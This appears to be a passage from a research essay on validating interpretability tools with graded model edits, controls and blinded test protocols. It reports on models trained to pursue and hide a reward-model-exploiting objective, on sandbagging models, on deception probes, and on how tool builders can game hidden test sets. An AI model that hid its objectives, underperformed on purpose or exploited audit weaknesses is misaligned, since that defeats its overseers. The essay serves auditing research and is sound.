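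The 6,000 questions also provide less evidence than 6,000 independent ones would, because each group of 300 concerned the same edited model. Accuracy varied by as much as tenfold between secret words. Torrielli and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis by resampling whole words instead of single answers, and the ranking of the methods held in nearly every resample. This check requires more than one edited model, no matter how many answers the oracle gives.

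## Should a stronger edit produce a stronger reading?

A tester can make the same edit at several strengths, instead of just once, and check whether the tool's reading rises with the edit's strength. Suppose a tool scores a model for flattery before and after a single edit. If the scores are pure noise, the second will be higher half the time. With four increasing strengths, there are five readings, including one for the unedited model, and noise can put them in any of 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Only one of those orders rises at every step, so noise produces it less than 1% of the time.

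An ordered series also helps to rule out a tool that only detects that something changed, because its reading would jump at the first strength and then stay about the same. A tool that measures the size of the change is harder to rule out, because its reading also rises at every step. The tester can identify it by running the edit in both directions. If a model is steered toward flattery by 1 and 2 units, and away from it by the same amounts, a flattery reading should be lowest at −2 and highest at +2, whereas a reading of the size of the change would be lowest at 0 and high at both ends.

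### Four ways to grade an edit

- Steering adds αd to the activations, and the tester varies the coefficient α.
- Weight interpolation blends the original weights θ0 with the edited weights θ1, using θ(λ) = θ0 + λ(θ1 − θ0). Setting λ = 0 gives the original model and λ = 1 the fully edited one.
- A scaled adapter works for a common kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. The tester multiplies this addition by a number s. If the adapter is the only change, this is the same as weight interpolation with λ = s.
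- For a data series, the tester trains several models with different shares of quirk examples, such as 10%, 30% and 100%.

(Cascading randomization is also graded, but it destroys everything the network learned.)

The first three methods vary the strength of a single edit. The fourth needs a new training run for every step, and random differences between runs can put the results out of order. The training material must also stay the same apart from the share. Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on Taboo models, whose training data was 90% ordinary chat, and on models trained on harmful advice, whose data was 50% chat. The two kinds of model learned different things, so their results can't be treated as weaker and stronger versions of one edit.

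Equal steps in λ rarely change the model's output by equal amounts. Suppose a network computes w₂·ReLU(w₁x), and fine-tuning raises both weights from 1 to 3. At x = 1, the output rises from 1 to 9. At λ = 0.5, both weights are 2 and the output is 4, so half of the weight change produces only 37.5% of the change in output.

### Comparing the reading with behavior

A tester should therefore measure the model's behavior at every strength and compare the reading with that, not with λ or α. The figures below are invented:

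| Steering strength | Flattering replies | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Tool B's readings always rise with the steering strength (a rank correlation of 1), while tool A's correlation with it is 0.7. Tool A has the higher correlation with the flattering replies, at 1 compared with 0.7 for tool B. If the tools are meant to measure how much the model flatters, tool A is better. If they are meant to measure what one layer contains, tool B's last reading could be right, and the tester needs a separate measurement at that layer rather than a comparison with the replies.

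Drops like the one in the last row do occur. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered a version of Qwen 3.5 toward five traits of AI agents. The model worked on 50 tasks in which it could run code, search the web or ask the user for help. Its behavior changed with the steering strength in three different ways:

- *Inverted U.* Steering toward autonomy at strength 2 cut questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The effect was about as large at strength 3. Above 5, the model stopped calling tools altogether.
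- *Phase transition.* Steering toward eagerness to use tools backfired at strength 2, where the share of tasks without any tool call rose from 38% to 58%. At strength 3 this share fell to 26%, and the model averaged 4.26 calls per task, compared with 1.34 without steering. Most were web searches.
- *Pure suppression.* Steering toward persistence or risk-taking made the model ask the user less often, but no strength led to significantly more of any other action.

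Yap tested only a few strengths for each trait, so these shapes are rough. They were also hard to predict. The probes behind the tool-use and risk directions fit their data almost equally well (R² of 0.792 and 0.795), but only the tool-use direction redirected the model's behavior. Even a strength that works well can have no effect if the tester applies it at the wrong time. Steering toward autonomy at strength 2 had no detectable effect when Yap applied it only while the model was writing, not while it was processing the prompt.

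In Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, the effect also peaks and then declines. Two small models answered factual questions and then stated how confident they were, usually far too confident. The researchers steered ten components that inflate this confidence and measured the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

| Strength | Error, Qwen2.5-3B | Error, Llama 3.2 3B |
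|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.492 | 0.570 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.338 |
| 0.4 | 0.166 | 0.196 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.063 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.020 |
| 0.7 | 0.167 | 0.027 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.031 |

The best strength removed 77.5% of the calibration error for Qwen and 96.5% for Llama. The later rise in error doesn't necessarily mean that the steering stopped working, because the gap between stated confidence and accuracy can shrink and grow again while confidence falls steadily. If a model is right 20% of the time and its stated confidence falls from 90% to 60%, then 20%, then 10%, the gap goes from 70 points to 40, then 0, then 10. If a tool reports the model's confidence, its readings should fall at every step. A tester who compared those readings with the calibration error instead of the stated confidence would wrongly fail the tool.

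The tester also has to measure behavior in the same setting where the tool examines the model. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models toward or away from refusing requests, both in ordinary chat and as agents with tools. On Qwen2.5-7B, one steering direction reached half of its full effect at strength 33.0 in chat but at 20.6 in the agent setting. On Llama 3.1 8B, reaching half the effect took more strength in the agent setting (5.9) than in chat (4.8). Comparing the settings at a single strength can be very misleading. The Qwen direction's effect on the agent was ten times its effect in chat at one strength and 0.84 times at another.

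### A scale based on behavior

To space the steps of a series evenly, the tester needs to know how much behavior each setting produces. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked this out for seven traits, including sycophancy and humor, in three small models. Their edit moves activations along a learned path, and its strength is how long the movement lasts. They point out that the strength alone doesn't show how much behavior will result. In one of their models, a trait score of 60 out of 100 required a strength of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination.

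The researchers had a language model score the subject model's answers at a range of strengths and fitted a curve with *isotonic regression*, which finds the closest set of values that never decreases. Where neighboring scores are out of order, it replaces them with their average. For example, if strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 give scores of 10, 30, 26 and 50, the fitted values are 10, 28, 28 and 50. They joined these values with straight lines and used the curve to find the strength needed for a target score. A target of 39 lies halfway between 28 and 50, so it needs a strength of 2.5. For a target on a flat stretch, such as 28, they took the lowest strength that reaches it. A target of 60 would be unreachable because the highest fitted value is 50.

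They fitted the curves on ten questions per trait and tested them on ten others, with target scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. Between 14 and 22 of the 28 targets were reachable, depending on the model, and the average score missed the reachable targets by 4.7 to 6.2 points. For sycophancy in Qwen3-8B, the scores for the four targets were 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. A tester could use the same procedure to choose strengths that make a model flatter a little, moderately and a lot, and then check whether the tool's readings are spaced accordingly.

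Isotonic regression assumes that a stronger edit never produces less of the behavior. Given scores of 10, 30, 50 and 20, it returns 10, 30, 35 and 35, which hides the collapse at the end. The tester should therefore plot the raw scores first and fit the curve only up to the peak. The tester should also check that the model's answers to new questions still make sense. Jin and colleagues chose the strongest settings that kept average coherence at 75 or more on their calibration questions, but on new questions, coherence stayed above that floor for only one of the three main traits in Llama 3.1 8B.

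### Controls at every strength

A steering coefficient of 10 may be enormous in one model and negligible in another, because activations differ greatly in length. One remedy is to express the strength relative to how much activations vary naturally. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. They computed a direction from the average activation for wrong answers to the average for right ones, and steered along it at seven strengths between −1 and 1. One unit was the standard deviation of the model's ordinary activations along that direction. These are the changes per unit in the logit of "Yes" compared with that of "No":

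| Direction | Change in logits per unit |
|---|---|
| Computed from the true labels | 2.39 |
| Computed from shuffled labels | 0.0018 |
| Random | 0.0001 |

The random directions control for the disturbance that any push of that size causes. The shuffled labels control for the possibility that the procedure might produce an effective direction from any two groups of examples. However, these figures are averages over 14 combinations of model and dataset, and positive and negative slopes can cancel, so a tester should also look at how far the individual control slopes spread around zero.

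Raising the edit strength from −1 to 1 along the true direction increased the share of answers that the models judged correct by only 9.3 percentage points, presumably because most judgments were not close. A tool's reading could correctly rise steadily over this range even though few answers change, so the tester should record logits as well as answers. The slope also depended on the layer and the wording. When the models had to answer "B" for correct and "A" for incorrect, the slope was 0.46 at three quarters of the model's depth and −0.16 at nine tenths.

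Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) show in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* what can go wrong when the strength of an edit isn't set relative to the scale of a model's activations. They steered models toward the right group of diagnoses, such as circulatory diseases, while the models wrote diagnoses for 1,624 hospital notes. The distance between the average activation for one group and the average for the others was typically 18.1 in Qwen3-8B and 666.6 in Gemma 3 4B. A strength that steers the Qwen model was about 2% of this distance in Gemma, where it changed 13 of the 1,624 answers, compared with 12 for a random direction.

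The edit had almost no effect, so a flat reading would have been correct. At 55% of the natural distance, 118 answers changed and the share of correct diagnoses rose by 1.2 percentage points, which is weak evidence of improvement (p = 0.08). The researchers recommend always reporting how many answers changed.

They also steered toward the wrong group of diagnoses, which made the answers worse. A similar control for a flattery tool would steer toward formality at the same relative strengths and check that the flattery reading doesn't rise. But pushes of equal length can disturb the model by different amounts. On Qwen3-8B, a push of length 100 along one version of the diagnosis direction raised the probability of the right answer by 0.003, while the same push along another version lowered it by 0.159.

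Tests of edit strength need a run with the steering code switched on and the coefficient set to 0. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) includes such a run. Its model always writes the most probable token, so sampling can't cause differences, and any difference between the answers at strength 0 and the original answers comes from the software.

At the high end of the scale, the tester has to leave out strengths at which the model breaks down. In one of Pinto's experiments, on OLMo 2 7B, the steering effect was 0.995 at strength 30 and −0.005 at strength 43, where the agent's answers were no longer coherent. A standard S-shaped curve fitted to these points put the halfway point at 37.1, beyond the collapse. This made the agent seem to need 20.4 more units of steering than the chat model, the largest positive difference in the study. Reading the halfway point directly from the data suggested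 that the agent needed 3.6 fewer units, and Pinto excluded the result.

The tool should stay frozen throughout the series. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), models play a game in which they report a secret number, 0 or 1, truthfully to allies and falsely to rivals. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B instructions to deceive in 14 different wordings and tested whether probes could recover the true number when the model was talking to a rival. Probes trained separately for each wording, using only conversations with allies, scored from 0.080 to 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing. A single frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one wording, the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were perfect on conversations with allies.

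A tester who retrained a probe at each strength could therefore see a dramatic curve caused by the retraining. But a frozen probe can miss information that the edit has moved. When Jayabahu applied frozen probes to a harder version of the game, in which the model had to work out the number itself, the score fell as low as 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe.

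### When the tool discards the strength

Some tools can't show how strong an edit is because they rescale their input. An activation oracle brings every vector it receives to a fixed length, so that vectors from different sources need no separate calibration. Karvonen and colleagues sometimes gave their oracles the difference between a fine-tuned model's activation and the original's. Suppose a tester interpolates the weights and the difference is d at λ = 0.1 and 10d at λ = 1. Since

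10d / ‖10d‖ = d / ‖d‖

the oracle receives exactly the same input both times. A flat reading is then the only correct outcome, apart from sampling noise. In practice the difference also turns somewhat as λ grows, so the oracle's answers may change, but they would be responding to the turn and not to the added strength.

Rescaling also magnifies trivial differences. If a software update shifts the activations by a thousandth of the length of d, the oracle receives that shift scaled to the same length as the real edit. At λ = 0 the difference is zero and has no direction.

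The problem is less severe if the oracle receives the whole activation from the edited model. Suppose the original activation h has length 10, and the edit adds λd, where d has length 1 and is at right angles to h. The angle between h and h + λd is then arctan(λ/10):

| λ | Angle from the original activation | Share of the rescaled vector along d |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7° | 0.10 |
| 10 | 45° | 0.71 |
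| 100 | 84.3° | 0.995 |

The oracle can detect an edit's strength only through the change in the vector's direction, which isn't proportional to the strength. Raising the strength from 1 to 10 turns the vector by 39.3°, and so does raising it from 10 to 100. A reading that levels off at high strengths may therefore be accurate. If d points in the same direction as h, the edit changes only the vector's length, and the oracle can't detect it.

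An activation's length may not matter much for most concepts. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compared probes across seven language models and four sets of concepts. Probes trained on rescaled activations did nearly as well as probes trained on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing. This suggests that rescaling preserves most of the information about which concept is present, but it doesn't show how well a tool can recover the strength of an edit.

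Natural language autoencoders have the same limitation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every activation to the same fixed length. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues used these tools to describe differences between models, the descriptions could not depend on how long the differences were. The researchers separately calculated an *activation shift*, the squared distance between the two models' rescaled activations divided by the typical spread among neutral prompts. A value of 1 means that fine-tuning moved the activation about as far as neutral prompts normally differ. For Taboo models, the median shift ranged across base models from 0.26 to 0.72 on prompts about the game and from 0.09 to 0.18 on neutral prompts. A tester can report this number next to each description so that readers know whether "something about the moon" refers to a small or large change.

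The force with which edits are inserted into the oracle is a setting of the tool, and changing it can affect the answers even when the subject model stays the same. Bauer and colleagues found that a higher setting slightly improved their oracles overall and raised the score on a hallucination measure from 79% to 85%. The tester should therefore keep this setting fixed for the whole series, even if inserting stronger edits with more force seems like a way to restore the lost information.

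### Flat, stepped and non-monotone readings

The same curve can count for or against a tool, depending on what the model did:

| Reading as the edit gets stronger | If the behavior rises steadily | If the behavior has the same shape |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | The tool misses the change, or rescaling removes it | The edit didn't work, so the tool may be right |
| Stepped | The tool has a threshold, or only detects that something changed | The model switches from one mode to another |
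| Rises, then falls | The tool fails on activations unlike those it was built for | The edit overshot or the model broke down |

A flat reading can also come from a score that is already near the end of its scale, or from an oracle that answers "No" by default.

Sudden jumps in the reading are common with sparse autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the most active features, say 64. Suppose a flattery feature ranks 80th in the original model. Its reading is 0, and stays at 0 as steering raises it to 70th. Once it enters the top 64, the reading jumps to the feature's full value. The tester can check for this by looking at the feature's value before the cutoff is applied.

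Some steps have less obvious causes. Jayabahu followed a probe through three training runs in which Llama 3.1 8B learned to deceive rivals. The probe's score at the last layer collapsed only once the model was deceiving them almost every time. In the middle layers, the truth remained readable throughout. A tester who compared only the first and last models would have seen that the score fell, but not that it stayed high for most of the training.

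A reading that rises in a straight line as the edit gets stronger, while behavior stays the same, is suspicious. The tester may have steered along the tool's own direction, which makes the test circular. Jayabahu took a model that lied to rivals on every trial and steered it along the direction of a probe that identified the true number perfectly. Steering by up to 1.35 times the length of a typical activation made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. The probe's score, before any conversion to a probability, must still rise in exact proportion to the steering.

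## What should be hidden from a builder who may have shaped the tool to pass?

A builder who knows which edits a tester will make can produce a tool that handles only those edits. The crudest version is a lookup table that recognizes each edited model by its weights and prints a report the builder wrote beforehand. It would satisfy every change, invariance and locality relation without analyzing how any of the models work.

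Ordinary tuning can have much the same effect without any intent to cheat. Suppose a builder tries 20 versions of a worthless tool, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the builder will keep that one. An AI system that designs tools in a loop can try thousands of versions. Hiding the edits until the tool is finished protects against both cheating and luck, so the tester doesn't need to know which one occurred.

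### Edits, families and methods

There are three things a tester can withhold:

| Withheld | Example | What a builder who knew it could do |
|---|---|---|
| The particular edits | One copy flatters poets, another gives Porto as Messi's club | Store the right report for each copy |
| The families of edit | Habits, false facts, secret words | Build a tool that looks only for these |
| The methods of making edits | ROME, synthetic documents, DPO | Build a tool that detects the traces of the method |

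Hiding only the particular edits leaves the builder a lot of room to tune the tool. A builder who knows that every test model plays Taboo can make a tool that lists out-of-place nouns. That tool will do well on secret words the builder has never seen, but it may be useless for finding a habit such as flattery.

The methods matter because a tool's success often depends on them, as it did with the submarine models and AuditBench.

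Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt a model with a hidden objective, using DPO in place of the original's reinforcement learning. Two prompting techniques had made the original reveal its objective. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation worked in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a text about the assistant worked in 11.4%. On the finished replica, both rates fell to nearly zero. The replica also had a different base model and different training against confessing, so the switch to DPO may not be the reason. But anyone who had tuned these techniques on the original would have overestimated how well they work.

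### What the builder needs to know

A test is unfair if the builder has to guess what the tool should do. Before the test, the builder should state which models, layers, languages and behaviors the tool covers, and the tester should choose edits only within that scope. For example, a tool that reads layer 20 can't detect a change made at layer 30, so missing that change shouldn't count against it. Declaring a narrow scope makes the test easier, but a pass is evidence only that the tool works within that scope.

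The builder also needs the input format, the computing limits, the relations the reports must satisfy and the rule for turning a report into a pass or a fail. The builder can debug the tool on some published model organisms. The builder should not learn what share of the test models are unedited, because they could then set the tool's threshold to flag exactly the right share.

### A protocol

1. *Write down the edit distribution.* The tester lists the possible edits, including their families, methods and strengths, and gives each a probability. The tester then publishes a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list.
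2. *Freeze the tool.* The builder hands over the weights, prompts, settings and software, with a fixed version of any language model that the tool calls. The tester runs everything offline so that the tool can't send information about the test models back to the builder.
3. *Draw the edits.* The tester uses a random number that nobody could have known before the freeze, such as the result of a later lottery. The tester makes the edits and discards any that fail the manipulation check.
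4. *Add sham edits and unedited copies.* All the models get neutral names, the same file format and a random order.
5. *Blind whoever reads the reports.* The reader, whether a person or a language model, doesn't know which report belongs to which model.
6. *Limit feedback.* The builder learns only whether the tool passed.
7. *Retire the edits.* After a pass, or once the agreed number of attempts runs out, the tester publishes the edits and never uses them as a hidden test again.

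Drawing the edits after the freeze keeps the builder from preparing for them and the tester from picking ones that this particular tool is likely to miss. The hash lets the builder confirm later that the tester didn't change the list.

Including unedited copies exposes a tool or an auditor that reports a problem in every model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably tell those from the harmless ones. *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior* gives auditors pairs of similar models, one with hidden harmful behavior and one trained only on harmless data, and asks them to pick out the harmful one.

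Blinding matters most when reports are vague. If a report calls a model's tone "warm and appreciative", a reader who knows that the tester trained the model to flatter may count the report as a success. One remedy is to have the reader match five reports to five descriptions of edits. A reader who guesses has a 1 in 120 chance of getting all five right.

### How many edits are enough?

If a tool fails on a share p of the edits in the distribution, it passes n independent draws with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.05 and n = 59, this is 0.0485. A tester who sees no failures in 59 draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 5%. Other limits need different numbers of draws:

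| Highest failure rate (95% confidence) | Draws needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

Allowing a single failure raises the number for 5% from 59 to 93.

Fewer draws can be enough to catch a tool with large gaps. Suppose there are ten equally likely families of edits and the tool works on eight of them. It passes 10 random draws with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and 20 draws with probability about 0.01. With only ten families, though, the tester can catch this tool every time by testing one edit from each. Random draws are more useful when there are too many families to cover.

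The draws have to be independent. If a tester picks three families and makes about 20 edits from each, the 59 or 60 edits include only three independent draws of a family. At 95% confidence, three successes are compatible with a tool that fails on up to 63% of families (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

The bound also applies only to the distribution on the tester's list. Secret words are easy to train into a model, so a tester might let them make up 90% of the draws. A tool that detects only secret words would fail only 10% of draws on average, and would have a 35% chance of passing ten in a row. Problems in real models won't follow the tester's probabilities, which is another reason to report results for each family and method separately.

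### How feedback reveals the hidden set

Suppose a builder submits a tool, learns its score, changes the tool and submits it again. The edits to the model stay secret, but every score carries some information about them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues showed how much this can matter in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated examples with 10,000 random attributes each and labeled them at random, so no classifier could truly be more than 50% accurate. They used one set of 10,000 examples for training and kept back another, the holdout set, for checking.

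They selected attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training and holdout sets, kept the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set, and built a classifier from those. It was over 63% accurate on the holdout set. Using the holdout set to select the attributes had made it an unreliable test, even though nobody had trained on it.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a deliberate attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. A participant submits random answers, keeps the submissions that score better than half, and lets these vote on each answer. A tool's builder could do the same without ever seeing the hidden models. Take 100 hidden models, half of them edited:

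1. The tool combines a model's weights with a seed to produce an arbitrary but repeatable answer, "edited" or "unedited".
2. The builder submits 200 versions with different seeds. About 92 of them get more than 50 answers right, with an average of about 54.
3. The final tool calculates the answers of those 92 versions and goes with the majority. It gets about 80 of the 100 hidden models right.

On new models, this tool would be right half the time.

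The attack depends on exact scores. Blum and Hardt propose a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that previous best. In a simulated attack on 4,000 hidden labels, an ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the hidden set must grow roughly in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. A builder who uses many AI agents should therefore get one feedback allowance for all of them.

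Dwork and colleagues propose a different defense, called Thresholdout, which compares scores on the training and holdout sets. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout set. If they differ, it returns the holdout score with added noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops returning scores. For an interpretability tool, published edits could serve as the training set and hidden edits as the holdout set.

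Both defenses were designed for thousands of test cases, and few testers can fine-tune thousands of models. Ignoring constant factors, the Ladder's worst-case error for ten submissions and 59 edits is about 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the guarantee useless. Reducing the error to 0.1 would take nearly 12,000 edits.

With a small hidden set, a simpler approach is to tell the builder only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. Until then, the builder hears only "fail", so the next version can't depend on which edits the last one missed. The chance that a bad tool passes within ten attempts is at most ten times its chance of passing in one. With 104 edits, a tool that fails on 5% of edits passes a single attempt with probability 0.0048, so its chance of passing within ten attempts stays below 5%.

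Dwork and colleagues prove more generally that if the earlier answers could have taken k different forms, the risk of a misleading result is at most k times as high. Ten answers of "pass" or "fail" can take 1,024 forms if the tester continues after a pass. Ten exact scores out of 59 can take 60¹⁰ forms, or about 6 × 10¹⁷.

### The 2025 blind auditing game

Researchers have tried withholding an edit from the people who have to find it. In an auditing game, a red team gives a model a flaw and a blue team tries to find it. Evan Hubinger proposed such games in August 2021, according to the *AI Auditing* page of LessWrong, an online forum. A later proposal added a judge, who makes sure that the blue team succeeds by using its interpretability method and not by exploiting a weakness in the test. It also noted that confirming a model's internal property may itself require an interpretability tool,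 a problem that manipulation checks share.

Hubinger also worked on the best-known game, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues reported in 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general tendency to do whatever it was taught that reward models favor.

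Four blue teams knew neither the objective nor how the red team had instilled it. The organizers planned about a day of open investigation and then two days on one behavior, the model's habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to attribute this habit to the biases and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Result | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
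| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Found the objective | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Failed | over 70 |

(The hours for the first three teams run until they discovered that the model knew about the biases. Team 3 had the weights but in practice only prompted the model.)

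The game shows that a company can keep such a secret from its own researchers. The organizers had planned only one team with SAEs, but a member in New York found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the members in California were awake. The organizers moved that person and anyone else who had seen the solution to a separate team.

The result is weaker evidence about the tools. The member who solved it so quickly looked at SAE features active on the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." One of them led to the documents about the biases, which made up 0.01% of the training data the teams received. Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence to search the training data with a small, unrelated language model that ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and one of the documents came 20th. This search had no access to the audited model,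 so it works like a text-only baseline, and it suggests that the SAE may not have uncovered something the model was hiding, as it had first appeared to.

The SAEs did better in some follow-up tests. When the model added chocolate to recipes, features about the biases were active, whereas searching for such answers usually didn't find the documents. However, the researchers who ran these tests already knew what to look for.

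The game also departed from the protocol above in several ways:

- The instructions mentioned potentially concerning behaviors, and the winning sentence borrowed that phrase.
- There was no unedited copy, so every team could assume that there was something to find.
- The teams could train SAEs before the game on data that included the invented documents, so the tools weren't frozen before the edit.
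- The red team graded the answers and knew the solution, although the 90% rule left it little room for judgment.
- The red team left accidental clues. It forgot to remove telltale tags from 44 of about 70,000 training examples, which helped team 2. A fictional name that kept recurring in the invented texts led team 3 to the documents.

There were only four teams, and they differed in size, so their hours can't be used to rank the methods either. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues came closer to testing a frozen tool when they examined their replica with an existing SAE trained on ordinary Llama activations. One of the SAE's features was active both when the replica exploited biases and when it processed the documents about them. But the researchers knew the secret, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

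### A tool trained from false descriptions

A builder may offer a tool's training score as evidence that it works. But the score may reveal little about what the builder put into the tool, as a 2026 experiment with natural language autoencoders (NLAs) shows. Before reconstruction training, an NLA learns from descriptions written by Claude. The experimenters changed these descriptions and trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

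In one version, they told Claude to make every statement false. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training on reconstruction, the two NLAs had nearly the same score:

| | Normal descriptions | False descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained before reconstruction training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
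| Variance explained after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before it | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after it | 7.6% | 0.7% |

A claim counted as plausible if Claude Opus 4.8 judged it true of the text, so the last two rows don't measure whether the claims describe the model's computation. Someone who saw only the final reconstruction scores would think the two tools were about equally good, even though one made plausible claims about ten times as often.

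A likely reason is that Claude still quoted the last word of each text correctly, even when it made up the rest. An NLA trained only on the part of each description that covers the end of the text reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn to decode.

Reconstruction training removed some of what the experimenters added to the descriptions. When they ended every description with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared within 100 of 780 training steps. When they had Claude write a love of Carthage into the descriptions, mentions of the city fell to 0.6% within 200 steps. Descriptions have a length limit, so training drops words that don't help reconstruct the activation. False statements that do help can survive.

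The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and its normal NLA was far less accurate than the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built for Claude Opus 4.6. Still, the result suggests a weakness in some before-and-after tests. The NLA trained on false descriptions must produce different reports for different activations, or it couldn't reach 0.68, so it would probably pass a test that only requires the report to change after an edit. To catch it, the tester has to specify what the new report should contain and have a blinded reader check.

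### Objections to secrecy

The most serious objection to a hidden set is that it contains only what the tester thought of. If nobody on the tester's team imagines a certain kind of hidden behavior, 59 successes are no evidence that the tool would find it. Keeping the set secret doesn't solve this, but the tester can measure part of the problem by asking outsiders to contribute their own families of edits. If the tool passes on 95% of the tester's edits and 60% of the outsiders', the tester's list was too narrow, and 60% is probably the better guide to families that nobody has proposed yet. Even this estimate covers only edits that people can both imagine and build.

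Secrecy also hinders replication, since other researchers can't repeat a test without its edits. Publishing the edits, models and reports after the test solves most of this problem. Outsiders can then rerun the frozen tool on the same models and use the hash to check that the tester kept to the original list. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released their replica along with its training data. However, every new round then needs new edits, and anyone who tests a tool on a published model should assume that the tool's builder may have tuned it on that model.

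A builder may also guess the likely edits. Flattery, secret words and false facts about cakes appear in so many papers that a competent builder would prepare for them. This does no harm if it makes the tool better in general. To check whether it does, the tester can have several language models list the 100 most likely edits for such a test, and then score the tool separately on listed and unlisted edits. A tool that passes 28 of 30 listed edits and 12 of 30 unlisted ones has probably been tuned to the edits common in published papers. The tester should make this list only after the freeze and keep it from the builder, who could otherwise tune the tool to edits that aren't on it.
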